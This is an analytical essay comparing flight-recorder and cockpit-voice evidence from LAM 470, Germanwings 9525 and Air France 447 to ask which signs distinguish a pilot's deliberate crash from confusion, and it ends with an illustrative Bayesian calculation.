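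The movement of the thrust levers is harder to explain as part of a plan. About 20 seconds after the aircraft left 38,000 feet, someone pushed the levers forward and brought them back to idle within nine seconds. Extra thrust makes this kind of descent shallower, because the autopilot has to raise the nose to hold its target speed. The captain may have hesitated, or may have wanted to pick up speed before setting the target speed by hand, which he did 17 seconds later. The interim report records the movement but doesn't interpret it. Repeated reversals like this were part of the evidence for confusion on Air France 447, but here there was only one, and nearly all the other inputs that affected the flight path contributed to the descent.

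The air-conditioning and bleed air changes are also odd, since neither helps an aircraft descend. They raise the possibility that the captain was short of oxygen, which can confuse a pilot without his noticing. But the cabin stayed pressurised throughout, according to *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013*, the aviation safety site SKYbrary's account of the final report. Someone had also selected an altitude below the ground before touching the air supply.

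### "A clear intention", three weeks after the crash

On 21 December 2013, João de Abreu, the head of Mozambique's civil aviation authority, presented the Namibian investigators' preliminary report at a press conference in Maputo. He said that the captain's handling of the autopilot "denotes a clear intention" to bring the aircraft down, and that the reason was unknown. According to The Zimbabwean's *Mozambican plane crash deliberately caused by pilot* (2013), he reasoned that the actions required detailed knowledge of the aircraft's controls.

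That knowledge makes a series of accidental inputs unlikely, but an experienced captain dealing with an emergency would have shown it too. Abreu also said the captain had locked himself in. The cockpit door locks electronically when it closes, so the sound of the latch is no evidence of that. His failure to open the door when his colleague banged on it is much better evidence.

The interim report, a year later, was more cautious than Abreu. The investigators inferred which inputs a person had made but left the probable cause open. The trade news site FlightGlobal noted that they had not drawn conclusions, but said little in their statement countered the suspicion of sabotage.

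The Mozambican Association of Air Operators disputed Abreu's account, arguing that the captain had been following Embraer's procedures for averting disaster in an emergency. Several of the inputs that look most damning would also be part of a correct emergency descent. A pilot who has to descend quickly, for instance after losing cabin pressure, reduces the engines to idle, extends the speed brakes and flies fast.

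The rest of the record contradicts the objection. A pilot in an emergency descent levels off at a safe height where people can breathe, so he has no reason to select an altitude below ground. He would also be unlikely to wait about two minutes after selecting it before starting down. The final report found no depressurisation, fire or system malfunction, and the captain made no distress call. He also did not let the first officer back in, though an emergency would have been a good reason to do so.

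An opinion article in the Mozambican newspaper *Canal de Moçambique* (February 2015) disputed what it called the "suicide theory" on other grounds. It said that the aircraft had scraped along the ground for more than 600 metres instead of diving in nose first, and that neither report had explained why. It also asked about the aircraft's maintenance history and argued that the insurer would not have paid out for a suicide. The insurance argument is weak because airlines generally owe compensation to passengers' families whatever the pilot's motive.

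The published data largely resolve the question about the ground marks, though it was a fair one when the article appeared. The aircraft was at 5,150 feet at the first ground proximity alert and hit the ground at 3,390 feet 25 seconds later, an average descent of about 4,200 feet a minute. At around 300 knots, that gives a path about eight degrees below the horizontal. The final report gave a nose-down angle of about eight degrees just before impact and a debris trail of 487 metres. An autopilot descent can end at a shallow angle like this even if the person who set it up wanted to crash.

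The aircraft had descended much faster earlier, at up to 10,560 feet a minute. The descent probably slowed because the autopilot raised the nose to limit airspeed. The FDR shows the autopilot switching to its overspeed mode five times, three of them in the last 90 seconds.

### How the final report worded its finding

Namibia published its final report in April 2016. The statement of probable cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, attributes the crash to commands that "the person believed to be the Captain" gave to the autopilot and related systems. According to the statement, these inputs took the aircraft into "a sustained controlled descent and subsequent collision with the terrain". The statement refers to the other man as "the person believed to be the co-pilot" and does not mention suicide or intent.

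Both phrases reflect the lack of FDR data on who made an input. The investigators concluded that the captain was alone because the CVR contains no conversation after the first officer left. This is also an inference from something missing, but it is weaker than the autothrottle argument because two people can sit in a cockpit without talking. Fear of Landing adds that there was no sound of a struggle and no sign of an unexpected person on board. Together with the exchange before the first officer left, this makes the captain by far the most likely person to have made the inputs. The investigators recommended that ICAO look into cameras that would show who is at the controls and where their hands are.

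The Namibian's *Mozambique plane crash was intentional report* printed the probable cause as a quotation but dropped the qualification, describing the inputs only as "by the captain".

The body of the final report went further than its statement of cause. The investigators considered the inputs "commanded rather than inadvertent" because they were logical responses to what the autopilot was doing. The main example is the use of speed brakes, whose drag allowed a steeper descent at the same speed. Without them, the autopilot would have limited the descent to keep the speed down. The investigators saw this as a "desire to achieve the highest rate of descent in autopilot mode". The speed brakes alone would not establish that, since a pilot worried about flying too fast would also extend them, as one tried to do on Air France 447. The case is stronger because the target speed was also set repeatedly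 near the maximum and the target altitude was set below the ground. According to SKYbrary, the investigators considered all the evidence to show clear intent to set up a high-speed collision.

The report named one contributing factor, a breach of the airline's rule that a cabin attendant must come into the cockpit when a pilot leaves. The breach gave the captain his opportunity, but the first officer had asked to leave, and there is no evidence that the captain arranged it.

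### The captain's life and the missing motive

The investigators had no mechanical fault to pursue, so they turned to the captain. Namibia's director of accident investigation told New Era that the inquiry had "shifted from aircraft to human factor" (*Namibia heads to Mozambique to probe pilot's life*). His team interviewed the families and friends of both pilots.

The investigators learned that the captain had separated from his first wife almost ten years earlier but was still not divorced. His son had died in a car crash on 21 November 2012, a suspected suicide, and he had reportedly not attended the funeral. His youngest daughter had recently had heart surgery in South Africa. The investigators also asked Mozambique for details of his finances and insurance, but legal and bureaucratic obstacles kept them from getting any before the investigation ended.

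The investigators did not establish a motive. Bereavement, divorce and a child's illness are common among people who never harm anyone, so the captain's troubles add little to the flight data. The crash came just over a year after his son's death, which is suggestive, but the investigators examined his life when they already suspected him from the flight data, and almost any misfortune would have seemed relevant by then.

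Fear of Landing reports that drug and alcohol tests on the pilots' remains found nothing. The final report's wording, as AeroInside quotes it, is "None was found given the degree of fragmentation and degradation". If the remains were too badly damaged for a reliable test, a negative result does not show that the captain was sober. Investigators could draw a conclusion from the missing caution only because they had reason to expect one after a failure. They had much less reason to expect a detectable trace of drugs or alcohol in the captain's remains, even if he had used either.

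Two sources told The Aviation Herald, a website that covers air accidents, that the captain had asked not to fly that day and that the airline had refused. The site passed this to the Namibian investigators, but their final report does not mention it, so it remains unverified. Fear of Landing criticised the investigators for not pursuing the claim, and for apparently not finding out whether the captain had sought medical help or could have disclosed a mental health problem without losing his job.

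## Germanwings 9525: the rehearsal, the locked door and the steady descent

Nobody found evidence that the LAM captain had prepared for the crash before his colleague left the cockpit. The Germanwings 9525 FDR may contain evidence of such preparation, because it also recorded that morning's outbound flight with the same two pilots. BEA attributed the crash to a "deliberate and planned action" by the co-pilot, who had chosen to kill himself. The changes to the settings during the descent support "deliberate", while the outbound flight is the main recorded support for "planned". The evidence is weakest for the locked door, the best-known part of the story, because investigators could not identify the sound of the lock switch on the CVR.

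### The recorded sequence

The co-pilot, who was 27 and had 919 flying hours, was flying when the A320 levelled off at 38,000 feet at 9:27:20 (all times are UTC). The crew's last radio call was at 9:30:00, when the captain read back a clearance to fly straight to a navigation point called IRMAR. Eight seconds later he told the co-pilot he was leaving and asked him to take over the radio, and the co-pilot acknowledged. The cockpit door opened at 9:30:24 and closed three seconds later.

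At 9:30:53 the selected altitude went from 38,000 to 100 feet within one second. One second later, the autopilot changed to open descent, the mode a pilot engages by pulling the altitude knob, and the engines began to slow to idle. The table lists the later inputs alongside the attempts to reach the cockpit.

| Time (UTC) | Inputs in the cockpit | Calls and alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 9:33:12 | Target speed goes from automatic to manual, then to 308 knots | |
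| 9:33:35 | Target drops to 288 knots, then changes six times in 13 seconds and ends at 302 | Marseille control asks at 9:33:47 for the flight's cleared level, then calls twice more |
| 9:34:23 | Target rises to 323 knots | |
| 9:34:31 | | Door buzzer sounds for one second |
| 9:34:38 | | Marseille makes the first of three more calls |
| 9:35:03 | Target rises to 350 knots, the maximum | |
| 9:35:04 | | First of four interphone calls; knocking starts at 9:35:32 |
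| 9:39:30 | Small sidestick movements from 9:39:33 to 9:40:07 | First of five violent blows on the door |
| 9:40:41 | | Ground proximity warning starts |
| 9:41:06 | Recording ends | |

Marseille control called eleven times on three frequencies, a French military controller called three times, and the crew of another aircraft called once. Nobody in the cockpit answered these calls or the muffled voice outside that asked, at 9:37:13, for the door to be opened.

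Raising the target speed steepened the descent, because the autopilot had to lower the nose to reach it. The rate of descent rose after the first manual setting and later averaged about 3,500 feet a minute. The six changes in 13 seconds need not have been six separate decisions, because a knob passes through intermediate values as it turns. The drop from 308 to 288 knots is the only clear reversal, and within a minute and a half the target was at its maximum.

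### The outbound flight

On the way from Düsseldorf to Barcelona, the captain left the cockpit at 7:19:59, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Half a minute later, Bordeaux control told the crew to descend to 35,000 feet. The co-pilot read the instruction back and began the descent. At 7:20:50 the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, then rose to 49,000 feet, the highest value the selector accepts, and returned to 35,000 feet.

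The Bordeaux controller then cleared the flight to 21,000 feet, and by 7:21:16 that was the selected altitude. From 7:22:27 the selected altitude was 100 feet most of the time, with several changes, until it settled at 25,000 feet at 7:24:13. The captain's buzzer sounded two seconds later, and the door opened 14 seconds after that. The co-pilot had therefore removed the 100-foot setting before the captain came back, though 25,000 feet was not the level the controller had given him.

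BEA's slides, *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016), explain that these altitude selections did not change the flight path because the autopilot was already in a normal descent. They still carried some risk, because the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude. If 100 feet had been left selected, the aircraft could have descended through its cleared level. French radar received each aircraft's selected altitude, but in March 2015 controllers' screens did not yet display it, so nobody on the ground saw the selections.

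BEA wrote in its final report that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". It omitted this caution from the press text issued with the report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, and stated that the co-pilot "had practiced these autopilot settings".

If the episode was a rehearsal, it was incomplete. The co-pilot could have learned that the selector accepted 100 feet and that no alarm sounded and no controller reacted, but he did not start a descent with that setting or keep the captain out. His father later said that he often played with the controls, without ill effect. Simon Hradecky, who runs The Aviation Herald, suggested that the co-pilot, a former glider pilot, might have been checking where the current rate of descent would take the aircraft. Fear of Landing's *Pilot Suicide Disputed by Family* (2017) sets out both explanations. Hradecky's explanation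 fits a setting near the height of an airport, but it doesn't explain 49,000 feet. Running the knob to both ends of its range looks more like idle play or a test of what the selector would do.

The episode is suspicious because the co-pilot made the same selection about two hours later, again within a minute of being left alone, and this time let the aircraft follow it. But it is weak evidence of planning if he regularly did this on uneventful flights, as his father claims. Germanwings routinely analysed flight data, so a comparison with his earlier flights might have settled the point, but BEA's report describes no such comparison.

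### What the door lock requires

The cockpit door locks electrically whenever it closes. A spring-loaded switch between the pilots controls it, with positions marked UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK, and people in the cabin have a keypad. The result depends on which code they enter and what the pilot does:

- The normal code sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can check a camera picture of the doorway, and the door opens only if one of them holds the switch at UNLOCK.
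- The emergency code is for cases such as a collapsed pilot. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody touches the switch, the door then unlocks for five seconds.
- Selecting LOCK overrides either request and disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can cancel this at any time, or select LOCK again to restart the five minutes.

A pilot can therefore keep out a colleague who uses the normal code by doing nothing, and has to act only to block the emergency code. The CVR recorded one short buzz during the descent, at 9:34:31, and never the long one. BEA thought it extremely unlikely that the short buzz was an emergency request that the co-pilot cut off with the switch, because the airline's usual practice was to try the normal code first.

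The missing long buzz has three possible explanations: the co-pilot selected LOCK after the first request, nobody entered the emergency code, or the keypad failed. To look for the sound of the switch, BEA flew a similar Germanwings A320, whose door-lock components had the same part numbers, near Hamburg on 12 May 2015. The crew worked the switch, the keypad and other cockpit controls at a height and speed matching those at the time of the buzz, and recorded the sounds on the aircraft's CVR. This gave BEA more than 50 samples to compare with the accident recording.

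The lock switch was sometimes audible, but its sound varied with how the pilot let it spring back. The accident CVR contained more than a hundred noises after the captain left. Investigators identified some as movements of a seat, a table and an armrest, but most were too faint to identify, and they could not positively identify any use of the lock switch. BEA never found the source of one louder clack at the end of the buzz. It matched nothing in BEA's library, was louder than the switch, and did not cut the buzz short as a switch movement would have done.

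Investigators did not hear the switch, but they could easily have missed it, so this is hardly evidence either way. The case that the co-pilot used it rests on the sequence of events. The captain tried to get in for more than six and a half minutes, and he or the cabin crew very probably knew the emergency code. If anyone entered it on a working keypad, only someone using the switch could have stopped the long buzz and kept the door closed. This argument resembles the one from the missing caution on LAM 470 and has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the keypad worked.

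The description of the lock also limits when the co-pilot could have used it. If he had selected LOCK in the four minutes between the captain's departure and the first buzz, the disabled keypad would not have triggered the buzz, unless he had already cancelled the lockout. So he probably did not use the switch as soon as the captain left. A single selection just after the buzz would have expired at about 9:39:31, a minute and a half before the crash, so either he selected LOCK again or nobody tried the code after that. This calculation follows from BEA's account of the system, but BEA does not make it.

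The two flights can be compared without assuming anything about the switch. On both, the captain was away for about the same time before he sounded the buzzer. The door opened 14 seconds later on the outbound flight but never opened on the return flight.

### Was the co-pilot conscious?

An unconscious pilot would also have ignored the radio, the buzzer and the blows on the door. Before searchers found the FDR, incapacitation was a serious explanation for the crash. In *Germanwings 4U 9252 / GWI18G*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2015) explained that he had regarded the single 100-foot setting as the only demonstrated pilot action. He had thought a stroke or an epileptic seizure was consistent with the evidence, and he had not accepted that the co-pilot had clearly denied the captain entry.

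Ladkin changed his mind on 3 April, when BEA released its first reading of the FDR. According to BEA's web page on the investigation, *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the pilot had changed the autopilot setting several times during the descent to increase speed. Ladkin wrote that he no longer found the medical explanation plausible, and that deliberate action by the co-pilot was now the only explanation he did.

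The timing of the speed changes is better evidence that the co-pilot was conscious than their number is. The run of six ended at about the time the controller first asked for the flight's cleared level. The next increase came 36 seconds later, after two more calls, and the last one came 32 seconds after the door buzzer. The co-pilot was therefore working the controls while he left the radio and the door unanswered. His silence on the CVR could equally have meant that he had collapsed, but combined with the speed changes it is evidence that he was ignoring people.

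This argument covers only the flight up to 9:35:03. The FDR recorded no input that affected the flight in the last six minutes, and none was needed because the autopilot's targets were already set. The breathing on the CVR shows only that the co-pilot was alive, so he might have lost consciousness late in the descent. But that would not explain why he had earlier selected an altitude of 100 feet, steepened the descent and not answered a controller or his captain.

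A conscious but confused pilot is harder to rule out from the settings alone than an unconscious one, but the confusion would have to be unusual. No alarm sounded before the ground proximity warning, and BEA found no failure or fault that could have contributed to the crash. The aircraft began its descent in clear air above scattered cloud. Below about 15,000 feet it was out of cloud, with visibility of more than ten kilometres, so a pilot looking forward would have had several minutes to see the mountains. The Air France crew had false speeds, a misleading flight director and a warning that stopped at the wrong moments, but the Germanwings recorders show nothing comparable that would make a descent to 100 feet seem sensible.

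BEA records the small movements of the co-pilot's sidestick but does not interpret them. They began 93 seconds before impact, three seconds after the first violent blow on the door, and lasted about half a minute. They were too weak to disconnect the autopilot. The co-pilot may have rested his hand on the stick, flinched at the noise, or begun to take control and stopped. If his hand caused the movements, they suggest he was still awake, but they do not show whether he had second thoughts.

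The BEA suggested that the co-pilot did not respond "possibly because of cognitive constriction", the narrowed thinking that the suicidologist Edwin Shneidman described in suicidal people. This explanation assumes he was suicidal, so it can't be used as evidence that he was.

### The family's objections in 2017

On 24 March 2017, the second anniversary of the crash, the co-pilot's father held a press conference in Berlin with Tim van Beveren, an aviation journalist he had asked to examine the case. *Andreas Lubitz's Family Disputes Germanwings Suicide Scenario* (Wise, 2017) includes a reader's summary of what they presented. Wise had earlier concluded that the co-pilot was responsible, but thought it irresponsible to dismiss the claims without hearing them.

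Van Beveren's first complaint was that the French authorities had blamed the co-pilot within 48 hours. This is a fair criticism of their confidence at the time, as Ladkin's initial doubts suggest, but it does not affect the FDR evidence that came later. Van Beveren also objected that a pilot could not realistically shut the door and select a descent within one second, and said a simulator trial had confirmed this. In the recorded timeline, however, the door closed 26 seconds before the selected altitude changed, and it locked by itself.

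Hradecky's point about the autopilot is more substantial. He said the FDR showed it in two descent modes at once. According to Fear of Landing, Airbus confirmed that this is impossible, and Hradecky argued that either the data were invalid or the autopilot had malfunctioned. BEA did not publicly answer this point. He added that the FDR stores a changed setting without identifying what changed it, which is true of recorders in general. But Ladkin knew of the 100-foot setting before anyone had read the FDR, so that value does not depend on the recorder alone. A fault would also have had to produce the altitude change, the change of mode and then a series of speed changes over nearly two minutes.

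The family's side also questioned the door. Van Beveren had heard that the emergency code had failed on this aircraft days earlier, while the plane was on the ground, and that mechanics had been called. He said he learned of this two days after the crash and told the authorities, but that nobody investigated it. BEA's list of open defects does not include the keypad, though a fault that mechanics had already repaired would not appear there. The single buzz at 9:34:31 shows the keypad could still send a request. A broken digit could have blocked only the emergency code, which would weaken the case that the co-pilot used the lock switch but would not explain why he failed to open the door himself.

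Mediapart's *French Alps plane crash father co-pilot refutes son's suicide* describes another theory, that a carbon monoxide leak disabled the co-pilot while the captain was out of the cockpit. Carbon monoxide can confuse people before they collapse, so a leak could in principle explain both odd inputs and silence. But the captain had been in the same cockpit until half a minute before the descent and spoke normally as he left, and the co-pilot was still adjusting the speed more than four minutes later.

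Van Beveren also objected to BEA's medical conclusions, arguing that if the co-pilot was psychotic, BEA should have classified the crash as crew incapacitation. BEA thought that illness had probably impaired the co-pilot's judgement when he failed to report that he was unfit to fly. But a person who has lost touch with reality can still intend to crash. The illness is relevant to why he formed that intention and how responsible he was for it.

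BEA replied that the claims were "incompatible with the factual and recorded data". It also said, as quoted by Fear of Landing, that the co-pilot's breathing was normal and constant, and that he never tried to use the on-board telephone, call air traffic control, open the door or ask for the captain's help. Those facts alone would fit an unconscious man equally well. BEA's case depends on combining them with the speed changes, which the quoted reply does not mention.

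Fear of Landing answered that an accident would have required too many things to go wrong together. The co-pilot would have had to play with the altitude selector, become incapacitated while doing so, and leave false evidence of later inputs, while a faulty keypad kept the captain out. The article also pointed out that Hradecky was inconsistent, because he accepted the altitude changes on the outbound flight as the co-pilot's own but suggested that similar data from the return flight might come from a fault.

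### The 2025 challenge

Hradecky published a more radical version in March 2025, which AVweb's *Reopening Of Germanwings Investigation Urged* summarises. He argued that the captain was alone in the cockpit and incapacitated, and that the co-pilot was locked out. He blamed the descent on a faulty flight control unit, the panel on which pilots set the autopilot's targets. He had experimented with two such units and said they could start a descent without a command. He also thought the recorded altitude selections were too fast to have been made by hand. He called for an independent authority to reopen the investigation.

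An experiment showing that the unit can start a descent by itself would show that the fault is possible, but not that it happened on this flight. The speed of the selections is easier to test, because the outbound flight contains a similar jump to 100 feet and back within seconds. If a person could not make selections that quickly, the unit must also have malfunctioned on the outbound flight while one pilot happened to be out of the cockpit, and returned to a plausible altitude just before he came back. The theory also requires a fault that later raised the target speed in steps.

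Hradecky also pointed to a breathing rate of about 26 breaths a minute as a sign of incapacitation. That is fast for an adult at rest, and it seems inconsistent with the BEA's description of the breathing as normal. But fear or agitation can also cause fast breathing, so the rate does not distinguish a sick pilot from one who knows he is about to crash.

His claim about who was in the cockpit concerns a different part of the case. BEA relied on the recorded conversation, in which the captain said he was leaving. It also relied on attributing the breathing to the co-pilot, which depended partly on knowing when the captain was talking. If investigators had confused the two voices, both arguments would fail. Hradecky said that unpublished DNA results from remains at the site could settle the matter. AVweb reports his objection that the investigation had put the co-pilot in the left seat, but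 BEA's report describes the same sidestick as both the co-pilot's and the right-hand one, which places him in the usual right seat. Fear of Landing also reported in 2017 that the father accepted that his son was alone in the cockpit. Even if the two men had changed places, the question of intent would remain, because someone chose the settings that kept the aircraft descending.

aaatwood (2025), in *Germanwings pilot not cause of crash*, a thread on a pilots' forum, praised Hradecky's detective work. Another member answered within half an hour by asking how likely it was that a pilot's absence, his colleague's collapse, a failed keypad and a failed control unit would coincide. The first of these is routine, but the other three are not, and the theory offers no common cause for them. The challenge did not displace the accepted account in the press. Patzig (2026), in *Gericht urteilt an Hinterbliebenen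 von 149 Todesopfern vorbei*, an article on a court ruling in a case involving victims' relatives, still described the co-pilot as having steered the aircraft into the Alps.

### Evidence from outside the recorders

The Local's *Germanwings victims' families slam push to absolve co-pilot* (2017) reported that German prosecutors closed their case in January 2017 after concluding that the co-pilot was suicidal and solely responsible. It also reported that their evidence included his internet history, and that a prosecutor said he had looked up suicide methods and ways of locking a cockpit door.

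If the searches were his, they are much stronger evidence of planning than the altitude selections, because an idle pilot might turn a knob but has less reason to research both subjects. Van Beveren disputed where the searches came from. In the summary that Wise published, he said that the browsing history was on a third tablet, which someone else had given to police after the French announcement, and that the records lacked the numbers needed to tie them to that device. Flight data cannot answer these questions about how police obtained and handled the evidence.

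The medical evidence is less specific. In the months before the crash, the co-pilot consulted several doctors about problems with his sight and sleep, and eye specialists found no physical cause for the sight problems. Two weeks before the crash, one doctor referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. A sick-leave certificate covered the day of the crash, but Germanwings never received it. His father said the co-pilot had recovered from an earlier depression and was seeking help only for his eyesight.

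The co-pilot's relatives and private doctors exercised their right to refuse interviews with the BEA. Most of the experts it consulted thought the limited information might be consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, though they could not rule out other conditions. The German prosecutor said his office had never claimed the co-pilot was depressive. The recorded inputs are the same whatever the diagnosis, and mental illness alone, like the LAM captain's troubles, is poor evidence that a pilot meant to crash.

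In June 2025 BEA amended the medical passage of its report. The original text, which Aerossurance's *Germanwings* quotes, said that during his depression in 2008 and 2009 the co-pilot had suicidal thoughts, made "no suicide pacts" with his psychiatrist "and was hospitalized". BEA removed the last three words, which his family had disputed in 2017, saying that his only hospital stay was for a tonsil operation at the age of four. The amended report still states elsewhere that he declared a hospital admission on a medical form in April 2009. BEA did not change its account of the flight or its finding that the crash was deliberate.

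## Which signatures separated the flights, and which did not

Investigators judged each of the three flights on its own evidence. Comparing the flights shows which patterns would help someone who did not already know the findings. A pattern separates a deliberate crash from one caused by confusion only if it is clearly more likely under one explanation than the other, so that its likelihood ratio is well above or below 1.

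| Signature | Air France 447 | LAM 470 | Germanwings 9525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence against warnings | Mostly nose-up inputs through 54 seconds of continuous stall warning | "High speed" calls, then ground proximity alerts in the last 25 seconds; no recovery attempt | Ground proximity warning for the last 25 seconds; no recovery attempt |
| Preparatory acts | None found | Altitude below ground selected about two minutes before the descent | 100 feet selected on the outbound flight; possible use of the door lock |
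| Smooth or erratic inputs | Large, reversing stick movements, flown by hand | Autopilot descent; thrust levers moved forward and back once | Autopilot descent; target speed changed six times in 13 seconds |
| Response to other people | Called the captain, followed some instructions, offered the controls | No answer to banging on the door | No answer to 15 radio calls, the buzzer, the interphone or blows on the door |
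| Actions serve one goal | No: remedies for overspeed and for a stall | Mostly: a fast descent to below ground level | Mostly: a fast descent to below ground level |

The comparison is partly circular, because investigators used some of these patterns to decide which crashes were deliberate. There is some independent evidence for Germanwings, such as the internet searches, if the co-pilot made them. There is almost none for LAM 470, and Namibia's statement of probable cause does not mention intent. An analyst can therefore be more confident in rejecting a pattern that appears on all three flights than in accepting one that matches the verdicts.

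### Ignored warnings

All three flights stayed on course for a crash while alarms sounded, and the Air France flight, whose crew BEA considered confused, did so the longest. The Germanwings alarms came only in the last 25 seconds. BEA recorded a ground proximity warning, a Master Caution ten seconds before the collision and a Master Warning six seconds before it. If we ranked the two Airbus flights by how long the pilots ignored alarms, the Air France pilot would look more determined to crash than the Germanwings co-pilot.

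Most alarms detect a fault or an aircraft leaving its normal limits. A pilot who has the autopilot fly a descent within those limits sets off few alarms until the ground is close. A pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing may set off many, so a long list of ignored alarms can be evidence of confusion rather than intent.

Persistence is evidence of intent when investigators can show that the pilot understood the warning and could have acted on it. They can check this against how other crews behaved, as on Air France 447, or against the pilot's other actions. On LAM 470, whoever was at the controls kept adjusting the target speed near its maximum. He was paying attention to speed, so he probably understood the "high speed" voice warning, though a pilot might also adjust the speed in response to it.

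### Smooth descents and the autopilot

The two deliberate descents were smooth and the confused one was not, but that difference could come entirely from who or what was moving the control surfaces. An autopilot flew both deliberate descents, while the Air France pilot was flying by hand in turbulence. Because of this confound, a calm trace may not be a sign of intent.

BEA's Germanwings report lists 12 events since 1980, including deliberate crashes that pilots flew by hand. Investigators found that the captain of a Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 had disconnected the autopilot and dived into the ground in August 1994, but Morocco's pilots' union disputed this. The list also includes EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185, where intent is still disputed, so the 12 events cannot all be treated as confirmed deliberate crashes.

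Confused crews can also produce smooth traces. In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended steadily into a mountain with its autopilot on. The crew had probably entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Smoothness alone would not distinguish that descent from Germanwings 9525's.

Comparing the pilots' hand movements is fairer. The Germanwings target speed dropped by 20 knots, changed in a quick burst and then rose to its maximum. An analyst might well have called a sidestick trace with that pattern erratic. The brief push on the LAM thrust levers was not smooth either. People acting deliberately still overshoot a dial or change their minds about how to do something. Jerky inputs can also come from turbulence, an unfamiliar control or fear, none of which depends on what the pilot wants.

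### Silence

The pilots' responses to other people separated the flights more clearly. The Air France pilots talked to each other and called for help, but on the other two flights nobody in the cockpit answered the people outside it.

Answering a radio call requires much less of a pilot than responding correctly to an alarm. A pilot who hears a stall warning has to believe it and know which way to move the stick. When a controller asks what level he is cleared for, he only has to speak, and even a badly confused pilot can usually say that he has a problem. The Germanwings co-pilot had also agreed to take over the radio less than four minutes before the first such call.

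An unconscious pilot would also be silent, so the silence counts as evidence only because speed changes on both flights showed that someone was awake at the controls.

The lack of a distress call does not by itself show intent. It counted against the LAM 470 captain because a pilot making an emergency descent would normally report it, but the Air France 447 crew sent no distress call either. Pilots learn to control the aircraft before they talk to anyone, and a crew struggling to do that may never make a call. An autopilot descent leaves much more time to speak, so silence is more suspicious on LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 than on Air France 447.

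### Preparation and being alone

Only the two flights that investigators considered deliberate included possible preparatory acts. The best example is the LAM altitude selection. Pilots often select a lower altitude shortly before they start down, so the early selection was not strange in itself, but the selected altitude was below the ground. That setting served no purpose on a flight to Luanda, and it determined where the later descent would end.

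The Germanwings outbound flight is an earlier and more disputed example. Its weight as evidence depends on how often pilots turn the knob to its end when nothing is happening. If they do this on one flight in ten thousand, finding it on the morning of the crash is remarkable, unless this co-pilot did it habitually.

In its synopsis, BEA wrote that the co-pilot "waited until he was alone in the cockpit". The recordings support this order of events but don't quite establish that he was waiting. During the climb, a flight attendant spent more than three minutes in the cockpit and chatted with both pilots about the stop in Barcelona. Afterwards, the pilots discussed how to manage their delay. The captain then chose to leave, and the selected altitude changed 26 seconds after the door closed. It is reasonable to infer from that timing that the co-pilot waited, but the recordings would be the same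 if he had formed the intention only when the door closed.

Being alone in the cockpit gives a pilot the opportunity to crash deliberately, but it doesn't show intent by itself. Pilots are alone whenever a colleague goes to the toilet and nobody takes the empty seat. The Germanwings co-pilot had also been alone during an earlier flight on the morning of the crash, and that flight landed safely. A pilot can also crash deliberately with a colleague present, as the Royal Air Maroc captain did with a co-pilot beside him.

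A fatal descent that starts just after a colleague leaves the cockpit is better evidence of a deliberate act than the pilot merely being alone, because a mechanical fault is no more likely at that moment than at any other. Accidents that begin with a wrong setting, however, should also be more common when one pilot is out, because nobody is there to catch the other's mistake. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against a fault than against a slip, and investigators must also consider what the pilot entered and whether he corrected it.

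### What "one goal" has to mean

The inputs on Air France 447 worked against each other, while most of those on LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 contributed to a fast descent. This difference is among the clearest in the table, but a coherent set of inputs shows only that the pilot had a purpose. An emergency descent, which Mozambique's air operators proposed as an explanation for LAM 470, would also involve coherent inputs. To identify the purpose, investigators need an input that the competing purpose would not produce. On both flights, that was a target altitude below the terrain.

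Analysts also risk choosing the goal to fit the inputs. With enough freedom, they can find a goal for almost any series of actions and explain any that don't fit as hesitation. Both deliberate flights have inputs that the goal doesn't explain, such as the switched-off air-conditioning unit on LAM 470 and the brief drop in the Germanwings target speed.

One safeguard is to form a hypothesis about the pilot's goal from an early point in the record and check it against what came later. At 9:31 on the Germanwings flight, if the co-pilot wanted to reach the ground, he could be expected not to raise the selected altitude, slow the aircraft for long or let anyone in. If he was descending to escape a problem, he could be expected to select a safe altitude and probably make a radio call. Nearly everything recorded over the next ten minutes fitted the first hypothesis. On the Air France flight, no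 goal proposed when the pilot first pulled back would have predicted full thrust, idle thrust and an attempt to extend the speed brakes within the next two minutes.

### An illustrative calculation

Likelihood ratios can be combined with a starting estimate, using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously. Take crashes in which working controls carried an aircraft into the ground or sea, and suppose that one is deliberate for every 50 that are not. The prior odds of a deliberate crash are then 1 to 50. Suppose that ignored warnings are 1.5 times as likely in a deliberate crash as in any other, and that a pilot dialling an altitude below the ground while alone is 200 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the result is:

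1/50 × 1.5 × 200 = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of a deliberate crash, a probability of about 86%. The ignored warnings contribute almost nothing to this. The starting odds were 1 to 50, and the warnings alone would move them to about 1 to 33, while the altitude setting alone would move them to 4 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the ratio, which is the weakest input. If pilots dial such altitudes idly or by mistake more often than the example assumes, and the ratio is 20 instead of 200, the same calculation gives odds of 3 to 5, so a deliberate crash becomes less likely than not. BEA's list of 12 events is not enough to estimate the ratio. Someone would also have to count the same signs in a matching set of accidental crashes.

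The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. The example starts from flights that have already crashed. Someone watching the Germanwings outbound flight would have had to start from ordinary flights, of which perhaps one in ten million ends in a deliberate crash. Even a ratio of 200 would then give odds of only about 1 to 50,000. So although the selection looks incriminating in an accident report, it would have been nearly useless as an alarm at 7:20 that morning.

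### Evidence that comes in clusters

The calculation assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent, but they may not be, as the missing cautions on LAM 470 showed. When the Germanwings autopilot changed to open descent, the automatic engine control reduced the engines to idle. It would have done so whatever the pilot's reason for choosing that mode. Once the mode is in the calculation, idle thrust therefore has a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 6 to 1. An analyst who counted idle thrust as separate evidence, five times as likely in a deliberate descent, would wrongly raise the odds to 30 to 1.

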